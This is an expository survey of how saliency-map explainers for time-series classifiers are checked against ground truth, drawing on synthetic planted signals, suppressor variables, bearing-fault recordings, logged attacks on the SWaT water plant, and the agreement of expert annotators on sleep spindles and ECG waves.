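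The more complicated classifiers in the same experiment show another fault on Faber and colleagues' list, a model too weak for a fair comparison. On the autoregressive dataset, Serramazza and colleagues applied SHAP to ROCKET in two ways. With a separate classifier for each channel, accuracy was 95% and the map's F1 was 0.71. With all the channels joined end to end, accuracy was 73% and F1 was 0.18. A classifier that is wrong on about a quarter of the recordings has probably not learned the planted block properly, which is hardly the explainer's fault. But on the Gaussian dataset, both versions had 72% accuracy, and F1 was still 0.73 with separate channels and 0.24 with joined ones. There the explainer may be at fault, since SHAP had to assess 200 slices at once in the joined recording and only ten in each separate channel.

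Turbé and colleagues designed a dataset in which the classifier has to use time order. Each recording has six channels and lasts one second, with 500 time points. Every channel carries a slow sine wave as background. In two channels, chosen at random for each recording, the generator adds a faster sine wave that lasts 100 time points and starts at a random moment. The frequencies of the two fast waves, f₁ and f₂, are whole numbers drawn from 10 to 50. Each of the other four channels gets a square wave half of the time, as a distraction. The class is

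y = 0 if f₁ + f₂ < 60, and y = 1 otherwise.

No single value, average or wave is enough to identify the class reliably. If f₁ is 50, the sum always reaches 60, but if f₁ is 30, the class depends almost entirely on the other wave. A classifier that measured one wave perfectly and never used the other would be right about 75% of the time. Accuracy well above 75% is therefore good evidence that a classifier uses both planted waves.

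This does not show that the classifier uses all of either wave. A wave at 50 cycles per second completes ten cycles in its 100 time points, and a network might measure its frequency from only two or three cycles. A faithful map would then mark about a quarter of the window, and its recall would fall much as in the three-point example. The design makes the task more like real sensor data and ensures that the classifier needs the planted signal, but the mask still covers more than a classifier has to use.

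Turbé and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring maps on how the network responds to overwriting instead of on overlap with the mask. They first train the network on recordings in which random noise replaces up to 80% of the time points. Overwritten test recordings then resemble the training data, so a fall in the network's confidence reflects lost information rather than an unfamiliar input. On their synthetic data, with a Transformer, GradientSHAP and Shapley value sampling both scored 0.94, and Integrated Gradients scored 0.93. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model, scored 0.36, below the 0.41 of a random explanation.

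Anyone who wants to use the method to explain an existing network trained in the ordinary way would have to train a new one with noise, and the new network may not use the same time points as the old one.

### Channels that help without carrying class information

Data outside the planted region can also help a classifier, even when that data has no relation to the class. Suppose a sensor takes one reading from each of two channels. Channel A measures s + n, where s is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and n is noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Channel B measures only the same noise, n.

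Channel B alone carries no information about the class, and a classifier that uses only channel A can be right about 69% of the time. But A − B = s, so a classifier that subtracts B from A is always right. For example, if s is −1 and n is 3, channel A reads 2, which looks like the +1 class, but subtracting channel B's reading of 3 gives the correct −1.

Statisticians call a variable like channel B a suppressor. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), Wilming and colleagues describe suppressors as independent of the target on their own but dependent on it once other variables are known. The planted difference is entirely in channel A, so the oracle gives channel B a weight of 0, but the classifier gives the two channels weights of equal size. If the planted region covered 15 time points of channel A, and the classifier subtracted channel B at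 each of them, a faithful map would mark 30 points. The 15 points in channel B would count as errors, and F1 would be 0.67.

A suppressor can be in the same channel as the signal. In the CAR background, each value includes 0.9 times the previous one. The last point before the planted region has no shift, so a classifier can subtract 0.9 times that point's value from the first planted point, which removes 81% of the background's variance there without changing the shift. The mask marks the earlier point as irrelevant, although a classifier would have good reason to use it.

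Wilming and colleagues planted suppressors in simulated data and found that various explainers did not mark them as unimportant. They count this as a fault of the explainers because they think any feature an explanation highlights must have a real statistical relationship to the target. *XAI-TRIS* (2023), a benchmark of images with planted Tetris shapes, adopts nearly the same requirement. It suggests that parts of a photograph's background that capture the general lighting could act as suppressors.

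The argument for this requirement depends on how people use explanations. In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), Haufe and colleagues point out that experts will often not expect to see suppressors. Advice based on suppressors would also be useless in practice, because changing the value of channel B would change the classifier's output but not the patient or machine that the sensor measures.

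The argument against excluding suppressors from the mask is that the classifier does use channel B. If that channel's sensor fails and returns a constant 0, accuracy drops from 100% to 69%, and an engineer who relied on a map without channel B would have had no warning. The choice again depends on the map's purpose, because a mask that excludes suppressors is a sound standard for learning about the data but a poor one for learning about the classifier.

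The difference also affects how to read reports of improved explainers. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) convert the weights of a local linear model, such as LIME's, into a description of how the signal appears in the data. For a linear classifier, one such conversion replaces each channel's weight with the covariance between that channel and the output. In the example above, this gives 1 for channel A and 0 for channel B, the same values as the oracle. Their method beat other explainers on *XAI-TRIS*, where the planted shapes define the right answer. This is a real gain for anyone who shares the requirement, but it comes partly from how the benchmark defines the right answer, and the unconverted weights were better for the engineer.

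Wilming and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how often suppressors matter in practice, and they think this may differ considerably between fields. They recommend simulations with realistic data from the relevant field.

### Classes that a network chooses by default

The remaining premise, that a perfect explanation marks exactly what the classifier uses, is problematic when the classifier uses the absence of something. Faber and colleagues describe a network that must distinguish graphs with motif A from graphs with motif B. It can learn to answer B when it finds motif B and A otherwise. It then never uses motif A, so no explainer can find motif A by studying the network.

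A similar effect may explain why Baer and colleagues found that the mask score favoured one class and the perturbation score favoured the other. They averaged those results over ResNet and InceptionTime, a deep network that applies filters of several lengths side by side. The table uses their detailed figures to show each network separately, averaged over the two datasets with planted sine waves. Both networks were at least 99% accurate on these datasets. Class 1 has the stronger or longer wave.

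| Network | Mask score, class 0 | Mask score, class 1 | Perturbation score, class 0 | Perturbation score, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| InceptionTime | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

For InceptionTime, both scores are better for the class 1 maps. The scores conflict for ResNet, whose class 1 maps overlap the planted wave fairly well but score close to zero under perturbation. The same pattern appears with pulses of different lengths. With pulses of different heights, however, the perturbation score is better for class 0 on both networks, though InceptionTime was only 72% accurate on these pulses.

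In their earlier study, Baer and colleagues suggested that a classifier may associate the replacement values with one class, so that overwriting important points strengthens a prediction instead of weakening it. In the synthetic data, every training recording contains a wave, pulse, shift or trend. A recording with its feature overwritten belongs to neither class, and the class a network predicts for it is more or less an accident of training. If ResNet predicted class 1 for such recordings, overwriting the wave in a class 1 recording would barely lower the network's confidence, however good the map was. This is a guess, but it is easy to test by giving each network recordings of pure background and checking which class it predicts.

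If the guess is right, the low perturbation score is weak evidence of whether ResNet's maps are faithful. The guess wouldn't show that the mask score is valid either, because a network with a default class may need only one class's feature.

### Better generators and tests of the classifier

One reply to all these objections is to build better datasets. Faber and colleagues made three graph benchmarks meant to avoid the faults they had listed. Chaszczewicz reports that gradient-based explainers gave mixed results on them, two explainers designed for graphs did poorly, and no method did well on all three. Tortorella (2025) starts from real molecules and keeps only the subsets in which the presence of some substructure determines the class. That substructure, which occurs in nature, becomes the known answer. The selection also ensures that the usual graph networks can learn the pattern, but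 not that a given network has learned it.

Better generators haven't produced a stable ranking of explainers. Chaszczewicz describes a later generator that followed Faber and colleagues' advice. SubgraphX, a method made for graphs, came first on its synthetic data, but gradient-based methods came first on three real datasets modified to have unique answers. Turbé and colleagues got more consistent results with time series. Their sampling method for Shapley values had the best score, or shared it, in eight of nine combinations of dataset and network, and two of the three datasets were real. However, they scored all three datasets by overwriting, so the agreement doesn't show that mask scores would carry over from synthetic to real data.

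The other response is to test whether the classifier needs the planted region before using the mask to judge its maps. The classifier should first have high accuracy, since its map can't fairly be expected to show a signal it never learned. Overwriting everything outside the region should then leave its output nearly unchanged. A classifier that relies on a suppressor, or on a side effect of normalisation, would fail this test. Overwriting the region itself should reduce accuracy to chance level.

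The three-point classifier passes all of these tests on plain noise. To show that it uses only three of the 15 planted points, a tester has to overwrite parts of the region and check the classifier's output as well as its accuracy. If the tester sets the other 12 points to zero, the three-point classifier's output stays exactly the same. A classifier that averages all 15 points would still be right about 96% of the time, but its average would drop from about 1 to about 0.2, which shows that it had been using the zeroed points.

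Overwriting one part at a time can also mislead. Faber and colleagues describe a class that depends on whether a graph contains either motif A or motif B. When a graph contains both, removing just one changes nothing, so each looks unimportant even though the network uses both. A tester can catch this by removing parts in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and 15 planted points already have 32,768 subsets. For longer regions, testers have to try only a sample of the subsets or remove blocks of neighbouring points.

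The known answer can also come from the classifier instead of the data. Serramazza and colleagues mention work by Guidotti that derives it from a white-box classifier, whose workings can be inspected. For the three-point classifier, the answer would be the three points, and the faithful map would get an F1 of 1.00. The premises about what the classifier uses then hold by construction. But this only works for classifiers simple enough to read, which are the ones that least need an explainer.

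## Why real recordings have no oracle, and what comes closest

Real recordings have no planted region, because nobody wrote a rule that separates the classes. In the jump data, a label such as "stumble" applies to the whole recording, not to particular time points. Many datasets lack even a rough region. *GRAIL* (2026), which presents a method for explaining time series classifiers, scores maps against marked regions where they exist, but lists the score as undefined for FordA (engine recordings) and Wafer (semiconductor manufacturing recordings).

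Anyone writing the mask afterwards would have to decide how much to include, because the differences between two classes can be redundant and spread over a recording. A volunteer who intends to stumble may push off differently, hit the ground harder and take longer to stand still, and any one of these might be enough to recognise the class. Some differences are also unknown to everyone involved, like the first landing spike that surprised the biomechanics expert.

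Accidental cues make it harder to decide what a mask should include. Suppose a hospital recorded most of its heart patients on one machine and most of its healthy volunteers on another, and the two machines filter the signal slightly differently. The difference in filtering then separates the classes as reliably as the disease does. A mask of everything that differs between the classes would have to include the filter's effect, which may affect every time point, but a mask of the disease would leave it out. The maker of a synthetic dataset avoids this choice by giving both classes the same background.

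More recordings would show more precisely where the class averages differ, but the filter's effect would recur in every recording made on the same two machines. Averages also miss differences that lie in a combination of points, as in Turbé and colleagues' dataset, where the class depended on the sum of two frequencies.

### Two uses of the word "oracle"

Nguyen and colleagues say that domain experts can supply the oracle, but also that it exists only for synthetic data. These statements are compatible if "oracle" has a different meaning in each. In the first, it is whatever answer researchers agree to treat as the gold standard. In the second, it is a correct weight for every time point. Experts can supply the first but not the second, and Nguyen and colleagues call the experts' answers approximate.

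Only an exact mask of the planted region supports the claim that the oracle is an upper bound, because a map that disagrees with the mask is wrong about that region. An expert's region isn't an upper bound in the same sense, because a map that disagrees with it may have found something the expert missed.

Baer claims that real datasets "rarely" show which time points drive a prediction, which is a weaker claim than that of Nguyen and colleagues. The choice of "rarely" over "never" matters because people sometimes create the difference between the classes themselves, in real recordings or real machines.

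### A scale without a fixed top

Without an oracle, the top of AMEE's explanation power scale has no fixed reference, because AMEE rescales scores within the set of maps the user enters. Suppose that, with one referee and one way of overwriting, the area under the accuracy curve is 0.5875 for the oracle, 0.7800 for a poor explainer and 0.7875 for a random explanation. The explainer's rescaled area is (0.7800 − 0.5875) / (0.7875 − 0.5875) = 0.96, so its explanation power is 0.04. If the user removes the oracle, the same map scores 1.00, although its effect on the referee has not changed.

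For the jumps, Serramazza and colleagues joined the three channels end to end and ranked the explainers with AMEE. SHAP came first, but its score was close to that of the random explanation, which the ranking alone would not show.

The random explanation is still available on real data, so users can discard explainers that do worse than it. They can also report the areas before rescaling, which would show how small a lead of 0.0075 is. But they can't tell how much better a map could have been, and a score of 1.00 doesn't mean the same thing on different datasets.

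Without an oracle, researchers also lose a way to check the ranking procedure. On RareTime GaussianProcess, the oracle ranked sixth when researchers used only one way of overwriting, which was a sign that something might be wrong with the ranking. On a real dataset, they would not have had that sign.

### Patterns inserted into real recordings

An oracle requires a difference that somebody made, but the rest of the recording can come from a real sensor. Suppose a researcher takes 200 recordings of correct jumps, chooses 100 at random, and adds a small bump to points 300–320 of those. Because the choice is random, the two groups don't differ systematically in volunteer, strap or sampling, so apart from chance the bump is the only difference between them. A mask of those points is therefore an exact oracle.

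A researcher who adds a bump to a real recording knows the bump's channel, start, end and shape, but not which part of it a classifier uses. The test results also apply only to bumps. An explainer that finds bumps reliably may still do badly on a stumble, which changes the recording in ways the researcher didn't choose.

*Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) uses an inserted change that also establishes what the model responds to. Its models are anomaly detectors for industrial plants. They learn from normal operation to predict the next reading of every channel, and raise an alarm when the total squared error of their predictions passes a threshold. An explainer then ranks the channels by their contribution to the error.

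Fung and colleagues ran the detector on a stretch of normal data and treated its prediction as the true next reading, which made the error exactly zero. They then shifted one channel by two standard deviations. Any error came entirely from that shift, so the shifted channel was the right answer. They repeated this for every channel.

The simplest way to rank channels is by their prediction errors, without an explainer. In this test, three explainers usually did better: SHAP, LEMNA (which fits a mixture of linear models to altered inputs), and a gradient-based map. For one detector on data from a water-treatment plant, the shifted channel had an average rank of 16.4 by prediction error, 3.8 by LEMNA, and 2.6 by both SHAP and the gradient map.

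The test is artificial in one important way, because only one channel changes. In a working plant, a real change in a tank's level would also show in the flow readings and pump commands.

Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, inserted anomalies into data from an operating blast furnace with more than 100 sensors. They altered the readings of single sensors and of groups of correlated sensors, and the group changes are somewhat closer to how a furnace behaves. They report that their method consistently found the altered sensors, but they give no score for this test, and the data are confidential.

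### Machine faults made on purpose

Engineers can also create the difference in the machine itself and then record the machine running. The standard example is Case Western Reserve University's *Bearing Data Center*, a public collection of vibration recordings from a 2-horsepower electric motor. The experimenters used electrical discharges to cut a pit into the inner ring, the outer ring or a ball of a bearing, put the bearing back into the motor, and recorded the vibration at several loads. According to the university's *Apparatus & Procedures* page, the pits measure from 0.007 to 0.040 inches across.

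A pit causes an impact whenever another part of the bearing strikes it, and the impact makes the bearing and its housing ring at their natural frequencies. As Instrumentation & Measurement Magazine explains, the rate of the impacts follows from the geometry, provided that the balls roll without slipping and the machine runs steadily. If the outer ring stands still and the shaft turns f times a second, the balls travel round the bearing at a fraction c of the shaft's speed, where

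c = ½ · (1 − (d/D) · cos φ).

Here d is the diameter of a ball, D is the diameter of the circle through the balls' centres, and φ is the angle at which the balls touch the rings. With n balls, the balls hit a pit in the outer ring n·c·f times a second. They hit a pit in the inner ring, which turns with the shaft, n·(1 − c)·f times a second.

*SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) lists 107.55 hits a second for the outer ring and 162.45 for the inner ring at 30 turns a second. The two rates must add up to n·f. Their sum is 270, and 270 / 30 = 9, so the bearing has nine balls and c is 107.55 / 270 = 0.398. At the load Chen and colleagues used, the university's *Normal Baseline Data* page gives a speed of about 1,772 turns a minute, or 29.5 a second, so the outer-ring rate is 9 × 0.398 × 29.5, or about 106 hits a second. The sensor took 12,000 readings a second,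 so the hits come about 113 readings apart, and a recording of 2,000 readings contains 17 or 18 of them.

We therefore know the cause, location and size of the fault exactly, and the spacing of its traces almost exactly. We don't know when the first hit occurs, because that depends on where the balls were when the recording began, and the ringing after each hit has no definite end. Even a perfect mask of all 17 hits might mark more than a network uses, as with the planted waves in Turbé and colleagues' dataset.

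Chen and colleagues moved the explanation to the frequency spectrum, where the fault is easier to see than in the curve. How often the ringing restarts can be calculated from the bearing's geometry, but the pitch at which this motor rings cannot, so they had to read the pitches off the recordings. They found 2.87 and 3.4 kilohertz for the outer-ring fault. Pitches identified this way can reflect an accidental difference between the recordings as easily as an effect of the pit.

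Such differences are likely in Chen and colleagues' data. Each class has 119 recordings, or about 20 seconds of vibration, probably from a single bearing in a single mounting. Their network classified every test recording correctly, but if the training and test recordings came from the same run, a network that recognised the mounting would have done just as well.

Chen and colleagues' maps suggest the network relied partly on something other than the faults. The healthy recordings contain a strong component at a multiple of the shaft's speed, and SHAP gave weight to the absence of this component when explaining inner-ring and ball fault classifications. A mask of a pit's effects would not normally include a frequency at which the faulty bearing is quiet, but the network may well have used that frequency. The component could look weaker in faulty recordings simply because they rescaled each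 recording, and the impacts take up more of the total.

The researchers knew exactly what was wrong with each bearing, but that didn't give them a mask to score their explainer against. Instead, they measured how closely its maps agreed with SHAP's. They name the lack of a known "fault logic" in real datasets as an open problem.

### Logged attacks on a water plant

SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore, built for research. *DAICS* (2020) describes the plant's main dataset as 11 days of readings, taken once a second, from 25 sensors and 26 actuators, such as pumps and valves. During the last four days, the operators attacked the plant by overriding readings or commands. Each attack lasted between two minutes and nine hours, and the operators logged the devices involved and the start and end times.

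The log is an exact mask of the values the attackers changed. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2019) describes one attack in which the attackers fixed the reading of the tank-level sensor LIT101 at 700 millimetres and kept the outflow pump P101 running for 20 minutes. But the plant responds to an attack, whereas a synthetic background is unaffected by the planted signal. The effects reach other channels and outlast the attack, and this plant took a long time to return to its normal cycle. The log does not show how far the effects spread.

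Fung and colleagues used the logs for the broadest test so far of whether explainers find the manipulated device. They collected 156 manipulations: 43 from SWaT, 24 from a water-distribution plant called WADI, and 89 from a simulated chemical plant. For each manipulation, they ranked the channels and divided the manipulated channel's position by the number of channels. An average near 0 means the manipulated channel usually ranked near the top, while random ranking gives about 0.5.

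Kravchik and Shabtai had earlier traced eight of ten SWaT attacks to the right device using the few largest prediction errors. Over the larger set, the largest error belonged to the manipulated channel in only 24% to 39% of detected cases, depending on the neural network. The explainers did even worse when Fung and colleagues applied them at the moment of the alarm. The table gives the average ranks for three networks, a convolutional one (CNN) and two recurrent ones (GRU and LSTM). The right-hand column uses the 50 readings after the logged start of the attack.

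| Ranking by | At the alarm (CNN, GRU, LSTM) | From the logged start (CNN, GRU, LSTM) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 0.187, 0.141, 0.171 | 0.164, 0.146, 0.177 |
| Gradient map | 0.257, 0.221, 0.248 | 0.164, 0.150, 0.192 |
| SHAP | 0.224, 0.193, 0.214 | 0.167, 0.139, 0.171 |
| LEMNA | 0.246, 0.242, 0.236 | 0.112, 0.083, 0.107 |

The three explainers here did best when Fung and colleagues shifted a single channel in normal data. At the alarm, all three do worse than the raw errors on every network, so their success with an inserted change didn't carry over to manipulations in a system that responds. With the logged start, LEMNA is clearly the best method, while SHAP and the gradient map only roughly match the raw errors. But LEMNA's advantage depends on the logged start, which makes these datasets special and which an operator doesn't have.

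The explainers may be faithful despite their poor ranks at the alarm. In one SWaT attack, the operators raised the reading of a chemical sensor, AIT504, but the error was too small to set off one of the detectors. That detector's alarm came more than 100 seconds later, after other channels had drifted. A faithful explanation of that alarm would give much of the weight to the drifting channels, and this would count as a mistake when checked against the log.

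Even when the log records an attack's exact start time, the start may not be visible in the data. In another attack, the level reading fell by half a millimetre a second for seven minutes, a total of 210 millimetres but only five in the first ten seconds. Some manipulated values in SWaT lie well within the device's normal range, the closest only 0.06 standard deviations from the device's mean.

In later work, too, explanations sometimes point to a device affected by an attack rather than the one the attackers changed. *ShaTS* (2025) adapts SHAP by calculating Shapley values for groups of readings, such as all those from one device or one stage of the plant. In the first SWaT attack, the attackers manipulated the valve MV101, but the method gave the most weight, 31%, to the level sensor LIT101 in the same stage. When readings were grouped by stage, it correctly gave the most weight, 60%, to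 the first stage. In the second attack, it gave 82% to the pump that the attackers had manipulated. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) also focuses on LIT101 in an attack on MV101, and counts this as consistent with the log. That is reasonable if the aim is to send an engineer to the right tank, but it is a looser standard than identifying the manipulated device.

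*SRLR* (2025) classifies 19 of 36 SWaT attacks as tampering with actuator values. Fung and colleagues found that on–off actuators were especially hard for explainers. With the CNN and the logged start, LEMNA's average rank was 0.291 for on–off actuators, compared with 0.085 for sensors.

Mishra and colleagues tried to account for the links between devices. To test a sensor's importance, their method replaces its readings with those from three normal periods in which the other sensors behaved similarly. Ordinary SHAP may insert readings from any normal period, so it can pair the level of a full tank with the flow of an empty one. On SWaT, the better version of their method placed 54% of the manipulated devices among its top three, compared with 39% for *ShaTS* and 5.5% for KernelSHAP. Picking three of the 51 channels at random would find 5.9% on average, so KernelSHAP did no better than chance.

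This result doesn't contradict the better ranks for SHAP in Fung and colleagues' study, because the two groups counted differently. Fung and colleagues counted each manipulation once, while Mishra and colleagues averaged over all anomalous stretches of data, so a nine-hour attack counts for far more than a two-minute one. Most of those nine hours come long after the start, when the effects have spread.

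*From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) tries to explain how an attack's effects spread. In its SWaT example, the attackers hold a tank's level reading at a low value and the tank overflows. The method ranks the devices involved and traces the path from the false reading to the overflow. The false reading can be checked against the log, but the log has no entry for the path. The paper therefore judges the result by whether it fits the "intuitive cause-effect chain of the attack", and that judgment requires a person who understands the plant.

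## What domain experts can mark, and how well they agree with each other

Domain experts can often say roughly where two classes differ in a recording, even when nobody built the difference into the data. An expert region is the stretch of a recording, or the channel, that an expert names as important for a class. Researchers who check saliency maps against expert regions use them as approximate ground truth, while admitting that they are imprecise.

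How reliable expert annotations are as a standard for checking explanations depends on their form and on how closely another expert would reproduce them. It makes little sense to require an explanation map to match one expert's annotations more closely than another expert's annotations do.

### What an expert can supply

Marking one region for a whole class takes experts the least effort. For example, a sports scientist can annotate every stumble in the dataset by saying that a stumble shows at the end of a jump. But the region is vague, and it doesn't move when one athlete lands later than another.

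Marking segments in each recording is far more precise but takes far more work. The usual example is the electrocardiogram, on which a heartbeat normally consists of a small P wave, a tall, narrow QRS complex and a broad T wave. *LUDB* (2018) is a public database of ten-second electrocardiograms from 200 people. Two cardiologists marked the peaks and boundaries of the waves by eye, separately for each of the 12 leads (the channels of an electrocardiogram), for a total of 2,400 traces. The recordings have 500 readings a second, so a mark can be precise to 2 milliseconds. The marks only show where the waves are, so someone still has to decide which waves matter for a diagnosis before using the marks to check a saliency map.

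Marking takes more work when several people mark the same data. In *Massive online data annotation, crowdsourcing to generate high quality sleep spindle annotations*, Lacourse, Yetton and colleagues (2020) collected marks for sleep spindles in about 24 hours of recordings from 180 sleepers. Spindles are bursts of brain activity at 10 to 16 hertz that usually last 0.5 to 1 second. The experts, who were trained technologists, viewed the recordings in 25-second pieces, and their viewings added up to about 128 hours of signal.

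An expert can also name or rank the channels that matter, as when domain experts picked out channel y for the jumps. This takes one judgment per class, but it doesn't show when the important parts of the signal occur. It is also a weak test when there are few channels, because with three channels, a map that favours one at random picks the right one a third of the time.

In medicine, a professional guideline may already specify what an expert would mark. *Beyond Local Inspection* (Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues, 2026) turned guideline criteria for four heart conditions into regions of the heartbeat, which cardiologists then reviewed. For ischemia, a poor blood supply to the heart muscle, the paper marks the ST segment, the low stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave. For atrioventricular block, in which the signal from the upper chambers reaches the lower ones late or not at all,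 it marks the PR interval, from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex.

One rule covers every patient, so this takes much less work than marking recordings one by one, but regions don't capture the whole rule. The criteria for right bundle branch block include an M-shaped QRS complex in leads V1 and V2. A region can mark where the complex is, but not that its shape matters. Gumpfer and colleagues also applied their regions to all 12 leads, so a map gets credit for highlighting the right part of the heartbeat even in a lead that carries little information about the condition.

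Sometimes the best source of annotations is an account of how the data were produced. The attack logs of the SWaT water plant are an unusually exact account of this kind. For GunPoint, the account describes what the actors did. Those with a gun lifted a hand above the holster and reached down before pointing. If the makers of the dataset wrote such an account, the remaining work is to translate it into time points. However, it covers only the differences that the makers had in mind. For example, the signal dips at the end of the movement when the hand is empty, but this dip lies outside the region that Nguyen and colleagues took from the description.

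### How annotations go wrong

Annotated boundaries vary because many signals have no sharp edges. The T wave, for instance, fades gradually into the baseline. If two regions have the same length L and one begins s later than the other, their Dice score (twice the overlap divided by the sum of the lengths) is 1 − s/L, as long as they overlap. The same shift therefore lowers the score more for short regions. A shift of 20 milliseconds lowers it to 0.88 for a T wave of 172 milliseconds, but to 0.60 for a region of 50 milliseconds.

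Experts also leave some events unmarked. The QT Database, a standard collection of electrocardiograms, contains about 30 expert-marked heartbeats per recording. Jimenez-Perez, Alcaine and Camara (2021) prepared it for training a network in *Delineation of the electrocardiogram with a mixed-quality-annotations dataset using convolutional neural networks*. They found that the marks skipped some extrasystolic beats, which come early and out of rhythm, and added marks for 112 beats in six recordings. A skipped heartbeat is easy to recognise on review, but when a program detects a fainter event that the expert didn't mark, nobody can be sure which is wrong. *Automatic sleep spindle detection* compares detection programs with expert marks and suggests that many of the programs' apparent false alarms are real spindles that the experts missed.

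A region that is too wide causes the opposite problem, because maps get credit for marking the wrong thing. Gumpfer and colleagues tested this by moving the boundaries of their regions. Shifts of up to 10 time steps changed the ranking of explainers little. When they widened the regions by 20 steps, several explainers that had scored below chance on at least one condition rose above chance on all four. The wider regions included the tall QRS complex, where these explainers assigned most relevance whatever the condition.

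Seeing a model's output may influence an expert's annotations, and this influence is hard to detect afterwards. A cardiologist who sees a heat map highlighting the T wave can usually think of a reason why the T wave might matter. If the cardiologist then marks it, the map's score partly measures how persuasive the map was. Knowing the class label has a similar effect. An expert who knows that a jump ended in a stumble will look at the landing first.

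The display can also affect what an expert marks. Ray, Sockeel and colleagues (2015), in *Expert and crowd-sourced validation of an individualized sleep spindle detection method*, had two experts mark spindles in the same recordings of 15 sleepers. One used the conventional view, while the other also had a filtered trace that showed only activity between 11 and 16 hertz. Lacourse and colleagues report that the two experts agreed with an F1 of only 0.54, while a group of untrained people agreed at 0.81 with the expert who had worked under conditions similar to theirs. Pooling many people's marks removes a lot of noise, which favors the untrained group, but the gap still suggests that the display mattered at least as much as training.

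### Protocols that limit the errors

Hiding the labels and predictions from annotators protects against influence. Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues (2026), in *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution*, hid both from the two experts who annotated their electrocardiograms. But an expert who then arrives at a different diagnosis will mark evidence for a different class.

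Dobiczek and colleagues also set a minimum length for marked segments, 25 milliseconds in the early part of the heartbeat and 50 in the rest, and widened marks at single instants by 10 milliseconds on either side. The minimum keeps experts from marking segments so short that a tiny disagreement leaves no overlap. Even with this minimum, two experts whose 25-millisecond windows start 20 milliseconds apart get a Dice score of only 0.2.

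Some differences between experts' marks come from the display rather than from their judgment, and a protocol can remove them by showing every expert the same display. For *Dataset of manually measured QT intervals in the electrocardiogram*, four cardiologists and a biomedical engineer all marked the same lead at the same time and amplitude scales. A wave can begin later in one lead than in the group of leads as a whole, so experts who looked at different leads could have marked different times even if they interpreted the heartbeat the same way.

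Experts can also record how certain they are of each annotation. In *Sleep spindle alterations in patients with Parkinson's disease*, five experts worked independently and gave each spindle a weight of 1 for "definitely", 0.75 for "probably" or 0.5 for "maybe". Scoring can then penalize a map less for missing a "maybe" than for missing a spindle everyone was sure of.

Most of these projects combine marks from several annotators, but their methods differ. The two cardiologists behind *LUDB* decided on each mark together, so users get a single answer but no record of how much the two would have differed on their own. In *Variability of expert assessments of ECG time domain parameters*, Böck, Mörtl and colleagues (2023) had physicians work without seeing each other's marks and took the median, which a single outlying mark barely changes.

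Lacourse and colleagues averaged the experts' marks and kept the spindles whose average exceeded a threshold of 0.2 for younger sleepers and 0.35 for older ones. With five experts, two confident ones could therefore establish a spindle against the other three, so "consensus" here means something much weaker than unanimity. A higher threshold would leave fewer spindles and more omissions. They found that the benefit of adding people levels off at two to four experts, or three to ten untrained people, per piece of recording.

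### Agreement on sleep spindles

Sleep spindles are probably the best-studied example of events that experts mark in sensor recordings. Warby and colleagues (2014) collected expert marks on recordings from 110 sleepers, with an average of five experts per segment. According to Lacourse and colleagues, individual experts averaged an F1 of 0.67 against the experts' consensus.

*Automatic sleep spindle detection* reports that Wendt and colleagues compared experts directly and found an F1 of 0.61 between different experts and 0.72 when the same expert marked the same data again. An expert who can't reproduce their own marks more closely than this will not agree closely with anyone else, and more training in a shared definition would remove only part of the disagreement.

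Lacourse and colleagues found that agreement between experts depends on the recordings. They scored each expert against a consensus that excluded that expert's own marks. The average F1 was 0.76 for 100 sleepers aged 18 to 35, and 0.65 for 80 sleepers aged 50 to 76, whose spindles are fewer and weaker. These figures slightly overstate agreement, because the researchers chose the consensus threshold that gave individual experts the highest average score.

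They are also scores for events, and the rule for a match is lenient: an overlap of 20% is enough. Suppose the consensus has a spindle of 0.8 seconds and an expert marks one of the same length that overlaps it by 0.3 seconds. This counts as full agreement, but the Dice score of the two segments is 0.38. Lacourse and colleagues found that agreement falls as the required overlap rises. The experts would score below 0.76 if their marks were compared point by point, so 0.76 is not a suitable human baseline for comparing a saliency map with spindle marks in that way.

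*Automatic sleep spindle detection* reports that the choice of expert affected the results more than the choice of detection program. A ranking of programs or saliency maps based on one expert's marks could easily change if a different expert marked the data.

### Agreement on the waves of a heartbeat

Experts reading electrocardiograms differ over where a wave starts and ends, but rarely over whether it is there. Böck and colleagues asked 18 physicians experienced in reading electrocardiograms to mark 26 heartbeats, which a senior physician had chosen for their varied shapes. The table gives the resulting durations in milliseconds, averaged over the heartbeats.

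| Measurement | Median | Width of the middle half of physicians | Width from the 2nd to the 98th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| P wave | 97 | 16 | 53 |
| QRS complex | 117 | 7 | 39 |
| T wave | 172 | 29 | 89 |
| Start of P wave to start of QRS complex | 151 | 19 | 48 |
| Start of QRS complex to end of T wave | 403 | 15 | 68 |

Half of the physicians agreed very well on the QRS complex, to within 7 milliseconds. With 18 people, the last column covers nearly the full range, so one or two unusual readers can account for most of its much wider spread. The physicians were anaesthesiologists, intensive care specialists and internists, and cardiologists might agree more closely. Choosing unusual heartbeats probably also widened the spread.

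Even with those allowances, the spread is large compared with the differences doctors look for. Böck and colleagues point out that the interval in the last row varies by about 110 milliseconds among healthy people. Physicians' measurements of it in a single heartbeat spanned 68 milliseconds.

They also ran a standard program that finds wave boundaries and compared its output with each physician's annotations separately. The program's output was the same in every comparison, but the median difference in T wave duration ranged from 29 milliseconds in one direction to 19.5 in the other. A study that used only one of these physicians as its standard would have concluded that the program makes T waves too long or too short, depending on the physician.

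High correlations between experts can hide such differences, because observers who rank patients alike will correlate highly even if they place the boundaries at different points. In *The development and validation of an easy to use automatic QT-interval algorithm*, three observers measured the interval from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, and their results correlated at about 0.95. Yet for the two observers who were furthest apart on average, 95% of the differences were expected to fall between −25 and +37 milliseconds.

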